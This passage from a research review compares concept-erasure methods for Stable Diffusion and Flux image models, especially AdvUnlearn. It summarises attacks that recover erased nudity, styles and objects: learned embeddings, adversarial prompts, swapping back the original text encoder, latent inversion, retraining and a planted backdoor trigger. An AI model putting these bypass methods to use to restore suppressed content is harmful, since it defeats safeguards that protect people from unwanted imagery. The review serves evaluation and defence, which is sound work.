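The results for nudity are more mixed. SalUn was more robust, failing 16 times to AdvUnlearn's 30, but its FID was roughly double the original model's. Zhang and colleagues write that AdvUnlearn has "significantly better FID and CLIP scores" than SalUn, which is right about FID. But AdvUnlearn's CLIP score fell nearly as far as SalUn's, from the original model's 0.311 to 0.290, compared with 0.287 for SalUn. AdvUnlearn's images look about as realistic as ESD's but match their captions less well. EraseDiff and ScissorHands had even lower attack rates on nudity,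 2.11% and 7.04%, but the team left them out of the main comparison because they had stopped working as image generators and produced similar pictures whatever the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues report all of these rates without error bars, which they say would have taken too much computing. With 142 prompts, sampling error alone puts a margin of about seven percentage points on either side of the 21.13%. The ESD results also hint at the noise, since the attack on ESD's tench erasure succeeded 36% of the time in the UnlearnDiffAtk paper and 48% in this one. Most of the gaps between AdvUnlearn and ESD are much bigger than that, but the gap between 4% and 8% on tench is not.

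### Moving the encoder to other models

Because AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, a developer can train the encoder once and install it in other models that use the same kind. Zhang and colleagues have released their trained encoders for this purpose. They trained the nudity encoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it, without further training, in Stable Diffusion 1.5, DreamShaper and Protogen. The last two are customised image models that differ more from version 1.4 than version 1.5 does.

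| Model | ASR with original encoder (%) | ASR with AdvUnlearn encoder (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74 | 16.20 | 16.86 → 19.27 | 0.311 → 0.289 |
| Protogen | 83.10 | 42.96 | 20.63 → 24.47 | 0.314 → 0.298 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14 | 61.27 | 23.01 → 27.40 | 0.312 → 0.295 |

The encoder works as well on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as on the model it was trained for. On DreamShaper it gives little protection, since the attack still succeeds on 87 of 142 prompts, and image quality also drops. A developer with a customised model would probably have to retrain the encoder for that model.

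Anyone running an AdvUnlearn model on their own computer can undo the erasure without an attack. AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder and leaves the U-Net untouched, so they can simply put back the original encoder, a public model called CLIP ViT-L/14. ESD's advantage over a safety filter was that users had no separate component to remove, and AdvUnlearn lacks this advantage. Its robustness is most useful where a company runs the model itself and users can only type prompts.

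### Training time

On a single Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card, one iteration takes 78.57 seconds, so 1,000 iterations take about 22 hours. Most of that goes on the 30-step attack. The team therefore also tried a fast variant with a single step:

$$\delta=\delta_0-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{atk}(\theta,c+\delta_0)\right)$$

The fast variant of AdvUnlearn starts from a random prefix $\delta_0$ and moves every coordinate by the same amount $\alpha$, each in the direction that lowers the attack loss. An iteration takes 12.13 seconds and a full run about 3.4 hours. Comparing the iteration time with the full method's implies that each attack step takes roughly 2.3 seconds and the rest of the iteration about 10. The fast variant's ASR is 28.87%, which amounts to 11 more successful attacks than against the full method across 142 prompts, and its FID is slightly worse at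 19.92. For many developers, the shorter training time would be a sensible trade-off for these weaker results.

Another team reports longer run times in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, with 30 hours for 1,000 steps of the full method and 7 for the fast one. AdvUnlearn is practical for a company erasing one or two concepts, but the computing time grows quickly for one that has to handle removal requests from hundreds of artists. Researchers have since competed on speed. The method that Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in *TEA* also retrains only the text encoder, and takes five seconds.

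### The attack that still worked

AdvUnlearn defends much less well against one attack in the paper's own tests, a learned-embedding attack called CCE ("circumventing concept erasure"). The attacker collects several images of the erased concept, learns a vector that represents what they have in common, and inserts it into the prompt as if it were a new word.

| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk ASR (%) | CCE ASR (%) |
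|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13 | 39.44 |
| Van Gogh | 2 | 28 |
| Church | 6 | 36 |
| Parachute | 14 | 48 |
| Tench | 4 | 24 |
| Garbage truck | 8 | 44 |

Two other attacks that have to use real words, PEZ and PH2P, never exceeded a 6% success rate. Zhang and colleagues find CCE's success unsurprising because it can use any vector, which gives the attacker far more options than real words do, and because the technique behind it can teach a model to draw objects that weren't in its training data. On that view, some of CCE's successes may come from the attacker reintroducing the concept rather than from knowledge left in the model.

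That is a fair point, but it doesn't fully excuse the result, because AdvUnlearn trains against a similar attack that also optimises a free vector. The training attack takes only 30 small steps and uses no example images, which evidently doesn't prepare the model for a more thorough search. CCE also requires the attacker to feed vectors directly into the model, which is possible with access to the weights but not by typing prompts into a website.

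Zhang and colleagues list limitations that are almost all about computing. Training with a $K$-step attack takes nearly $K$ times as much compute, the retain set adds more, and the one-step shortcut loses some robustness. They ask for future work to reduce the compute without weakening the method. They do not list CCE or the fall in the CLIP score as limitations.

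## How have other researchers used the two papers, and have the results held up?

Other researchers now use UnlearnDiffAtk as a standard test of erased models and AdvUnlearn as a baseline for new erasure methods. Their experiments confirm that ESD is weak and that AdvUnlearn resists UnlearnDiffAtk much better. But two later studies report attacks that succeed more than half the time in bringing back what AdvUnlearn erased. Success rates for the same attack on the same method also vary widely between studies.

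### Who uses them

Intel hosts a public benchmark built on UnlearnDiffAtk on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. *UnlearnDiffAtk: Unlearned Diffusion Model Benchmark* lists the success rates before and after the attack, FID and the CLIP score for each erased model. A contributor, DamonDemon, revised the nudity results in June 2024 (*Update assets/nudity.csv*). Intel's page had only seven likes, and OPTML-Group's copy, *UnlearnDiffAtk-Unlearned-DM-Benchmark*, had one.

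The papers have had more influence through other teams' experiments. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2025) followed the UnlearnDiffAtk evaluation protocol and included AdvUnlearn among nine erasure methods. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) used UnlearnDiffAtk as one of several probes for leftover knowledge. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a new erasure method, lists UnlearnDiffAtk among the main threats to erasure. Two other studies repeated part of the original work by running UnlearnDiffAtk against AdvUnlearn: *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) and *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026). All of these researchers work on erasure themselves.

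### The same attack, with lower numbers

Both repeat studies measured much lower success rates for UnlearnDiffAtk than Zhang and colleagues had.

| Erased model | Original papers (%) | Later study (%) | Who ran it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 76.05 | 43.15 | Miksa and colleagues |
| AdvUnlearn, nudity | 21.13 | 3.40 | Miksa and colleagues |
| ESD, Van Gogh | 32 | 5.4 | Beerens and colleagues |
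| AdvUnlearn, church | 6 | 1.4 | Beerens and colleagues |

Much of the difference in the last two rows probably comes from how each team counted successes. Zhang and colleagues kept each prompt's original random seed and counted prompts. Beerens and colleagues let the seed vary, generated ten images for each of 50 prompts, and counted images. If an altered prompt produces a Van Gogh with its original seed but with only one of ten new seeds, the first method scores it as 100% and the second as 10%. Under the second method, 5.4% is 27 of 500 images.

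The two teams also used different classifiers. Zhang and colleagues trained one to tell painting styles apart, while Beerens and colleagues used a single zero-shot classifier, which compares an image with written labels and needs no training for the task. The choice could matter a lot for style, where loosening the original classifier's rule had more than doubled ESD's rate.

Both ways of counting are reasonable. Fixing the seed isolates the effect of the wording, while varying it better shows how often a prompt would work for someone who found and reused it.

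The nudity results of the two tests differ even before any attack. ESD failed on 20.42% of the unaltered prompts in the original test but on only 3.15% in the test by Miksa and colleagues, who followed the set-up of another erasure paper, STEREO. Their prompts were evidently easier for ESD to block. Most of their rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 95, but four of the eight in the UnlearnDiffAtk column don't, including AdvUnlearn's 3.40%. Those four may come from a different set of prompts or an earlier publication, so small differences in that column mean little.

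The ranking of ESD and AdvUnlearn has held up better than their scores. In the nudity comparison, AdvUnlearn again beats ESD by a wide margin under UnlearnDiffAtk. The scores themselves are only meaningful within a single study. *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*, a newer benchmarking library with nine standard metrics, points out that teams test their methods with different datasets, metrics and settings, which makes the results hard to compare.

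### Attacks that defeat AdvUnlearn

Miksa and colleagues tested nudity erasure against three attacks: UnlearnDiffAtk; Ring-A-Bell, which also searches for prompts; and CCE, the learned-embedding attack that AdvUnlearn had already had difficulty resisting in its own paper. The figures below are success rates in percent, except for the CLIP score, which is on a scale 100 times larger than in the AdvUnlearn paper.

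| Method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.73 | 90.27 | 90.52 | 94.73 | 31.33 |
| ESD | 3.15 | 43.15 | 35.79 | 86.31 | 31.32 |
| MACE | 6.31 | 41.93 | 5.26 | 66.31 | 29.41 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05 | 3.40 | 0.00 | 66.31 | 29.27 |
| STEREO | 1.05 | 4.21 | 2.10 | 4.21 | 30.23 |
| BARRIER | 3.15 | 37.89 | 16.84 | 13.68 | 30.39 |

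AdvUnlearn has the best results against both prompt attacks, but CCE succeeded against it on about 63 of 95 prompts. AdvUnlearn did no better against CCE than MACE, which doesn't train against attacks. CCE succeeded more often here than in AdvUnlearn's own paper (39.44%), while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded less often, so the easier prompts can't explain AdvUnlearn's poor result against CCE.

STEREO, which Srivatsan and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, combines a search for adversarial prompts with further fine-tuning. CCE succeeded against it on only four prompts. So training against attacks can protect a model from learned embeddings, and AdvUnlearn's weakness comes from its own design or settings. BARRIER, proposed by Miksa and colleagues, stops most CCE attacks without adversarial training but does poorly against UnlearnDiffAtk. AdvUnlearn shows the opposite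 pattern, so a developer who ran only one of these tests could easily pick the wrong model.

CCE succeeds less often against STEREO than against BARRIER, but nearly five times as often against AdvUnlearn. Miksa and colleagues obscure the AdvUnlearn result in the text of the BARRIER paper, where they write that both methods have lower attack success rates than their own, as one would expect of methods trained against these attacks.

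The table also confirms that AdvUnlearn lowers the model's CLIP score. Its score is the lowest of any method compared and about two points below the original model's, which matches the drop Zhang and colleagues reported. The comparison with ESD is less reliable because the paper gives ESD and UCE identical FID and CLIP scores in this experiment but different ones elsewhere, which looks like a copying error.

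A company that only accepts typed prompts could reasonably worry less about CCE, but RECORD, an attack from Beerens and colleagues, is harder to dismiss because it produces text prompts. Churches had been one of AdvUnlearn's successes, yet 57.0% of the images RECORD produced with AdvUnlearn's church model contained a church, compared with 1.4% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

Their scoring may put UnlearnDiffAtk at a disadvantage, since it was designed and tested with fixed seeds, and that could account for part of the gap between the two attacks. But the church model still failed, because the better attack produced churches in 285 of 500 images. The 6% in the original paper measured only how well the model resisted a weaker attack.

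For nudity, Beerens and colleagues found that attacks had almost no effect, with AdvUnlearn's rate at 38.4% without an attack and 39.2% with one. The 38.4% is oddly high. It is above the rate Zhang and colleagues measured under attack and far above the 1.05% in the BARRIER paper. The general-purpose classifier may label more pictures as nude than NudeNet does. If so, the 38.4% is a poor measure of how often the model produces nudity.

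### Retention, cost and side effects

AdvUnlearn's sensitivity to the choice of retain set leaves clear room for improvement. *AEGIS*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, addresses the trade-off between robustness and preserving the model's other abilities, and uses no retention data. BARRIER mathematically limits how much the output of chosen layers can change for inputs outside a region associated with the erased concept. It uses retained examples only to set the edges of the protected regions, and a developer without such examples can set the edges by hand. Miksa and colleagues say that BARRIER's guarantee covers only preservation and does not establish that the concept is gone.

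Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) address AdvUnlearn's computing time, which Zhang and colleagues themselves named as its main limitation. Their method, S-GRACE, builds its training attacks from a single sample and maps the erased concept to a similar substitute. They claim that it is more robust than earlier methods and needs significantly less computation.

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* that earlier evaluations mostly checked whether the target concept was gone and image quality had held up, and neglected wider side effects. This criticism applies to the AdvUnlearn paper, which relied on FID and CLIP scores averaged over everyday captions.

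STEREO shows why those averages can mislead. In the BARRIER paper, its CLIP score is only about one point below the original model's, which suggests mild damage. Lu and colleagues asked erased models for specific unrelated concepts and checked whether a classifier recognised them in the output. It did so 52.8% of the time for STEREO, against 70.4% for ESD-u and 75.0% for UCE. The two studies erased different concepts, so the comparison isn't clean, but a developer looking only at the CLIP score would have had no warning of this damage. The same check would be worth running on AdvUnlearn's object models, because their good FID and CLIP scores are a large part of the case for the method.

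### Inputs other than text, and newer models

Both of Jia's papers assume that an erased concept comes back through the prompt. *ErasureBench* (Weng, 2026) tests other routes and finds that erased concepts often return through them. When the tester could read the model's weights and started generation from a latent recovered from an image, the concept came back in more than half the outputs for nearly every category. Even an empty prompt was enough in most categories. AdvUnlearn offers little protection against this attack, because its retrained text encoder can affect the output only through any text supplied with the latent.

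Another open question is whether results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 apply to newer image generators. Flux, a newer model family, replaces the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It also learns a more direct path from noise to image (Jiang, 2026). Jiang's team developed ReFlux, the first attack made for such models. Their paper has the same main title, *Erased but Not Forgotten*, as a study of backdoors discussed below. They report that most existing erasure methods and attacks work less well on Flux because they were tailored to Stable Diffusion, and that erased Flux models remain unsafe.

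Figures in the BARRIER paper support the first half of that claim. Miksa and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts through each model and counted detections of exposed body parts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD-u cut the count from 743 to 123. On Flux, ESD cut it only from 605 to 506, even without any attack. UCE cut the Flux count to 173, but the CLIP score fell from 30.87 to 24.56. The Flux comparison doesn't include AdvUnlearn, but there is little reason to expect its encoder to transfer, since it had difficulties with DreamShaper, which is much more similar to the model it was trained on.

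### Does erasure remove a concept or suppress it?

Lu and colleagues describe two ways in which erasure might work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the model can still draw the concept, but the prompt no longer guides it towards the concept. In "destruction-based removal", the prompt still guides the model towards the concept, but the model has become unlikely to draw it and produces something similar instead. A user who types "church" can't tell the two apart, because neither produces a church.

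To tell them apart, they tested seven methods in several ways, on ten objects and three painting styles. In one test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest. The table, from the preprint, gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. High numbers are bad except in the last column.

| Method | Concept's name | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding | Finishing the picture | Unrelated concepts |
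|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

UCE and both versions of ESD look like avoidance, because the concept almost never appears when the prompt names it but is easy to bring back by other means. RECE, which repeatedly edits the weights to block inputs that regenerate the concept, shows the same pattern as AdvUnlearn in the BARRIER paper. UnlearnDiffAtk rarely gets past RECE but a learned embedding usually does, so a low UnlearnDiffAtk score is weak evidence that a concept is gone.

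Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make images of the concept less likely, is the best candidate for removal. It is also the worst at drawing unrelated things, so some of its apparent thoroughness may be general damage to the model. Lu and colleagues have evidence against damage being the whole explanation. As they increased the strength of the erasure, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one consistent substitute for the missing concept, as expected if the prompt still steered the model toward the concept and the model drew the nearest thing it could. ESD's substitutes varied widely. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance could sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

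Lu and colleagues' tests don't always agree. A model erased with Task Vector held up well against learned embeddings but could still recognisably fill in a masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Adding extra noise during generation recovered churches in some cases where UnlearnDiffAtk had failed, even from models erased with gradient ascent and STEREO. They kept the best of several images in that test, though, which makes the attack look more effective. In the final version of the paper, they conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept rather than eliminate it.

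Other teams have reached similar conclusions using different methods. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) found that concepts erased with ESD and UCE return after light retraining. *Erased but Not Forgotten* examines a backdoor attack in which a saboteur secretly ties a harmless-looking trigger to a concept before the developer erases it. Erasure often blocked the obvious prompt but left the trigger working.

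Rusanovsky and colleagues make the most sweeping claim, that fully erasing a concept "may be intractable". They took pictures of erased concepts and worked backwards to find starting noise from which the erased model would regenerate them. It worked for all nine methods, AdvUnlearn included. To judge whether such noise was plausible, they compared the erased pictures $E$ with ordinary reference photographs $R$:

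$$d=\frac{\text{distance of the noise for } E \text{ from random noise}}{\text{distance of the noise for } R \text{ from random noise}}$$

The distances are between log-likelihood distributions. A successful erasure should move $E$ far out and leave $R$ where it was, which gives a large $d$. Their illustration of a good result has a $d$ of about 43. The highest they measured was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes, and many erased models scored about the same as the original.

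This is good evidence that erased models can still render these pictures, but weaker evidence that they retain the concept. The starting noise has as many numbers as the compressed image, so it can encode much of the picture. A user would also never get this noise by chance. In the case they plot, where EraseDiff erased nudity, random noise has an average negative log-likelihood of about 23,300 with a standard deviation of 91, while the recovered noise averages at least 24,400, about twelve standard deviations higher. The noise recovered for ordinary photographs is similarly unlikely, which is why $d$ stays low.

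Retraining raises a similar doubt, since it can introduce a concept the model never had. Zhang and colleagues argued that CCE's learned embeddings can do the same. STEREO's result is the best evidence against their argument. If CCE mostly taught models something new, it should have worked on STEREO too, but it succeeded on only four prompts there, compared with 63 for AdvUnlearn. Most of those 63 successes therefore probably drew on knowledge that AdvUnlearn had left in place. This inference isn't certain, because STEREO may have lost some of the general drawing ability that CCE relies on.

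Judging by its design, AdvUnlearn also suppresses concepts rather than removing them, even where it suppresses them very well. The erased model keeps the original U-Net, so it can still draw whatever that U-Net could.
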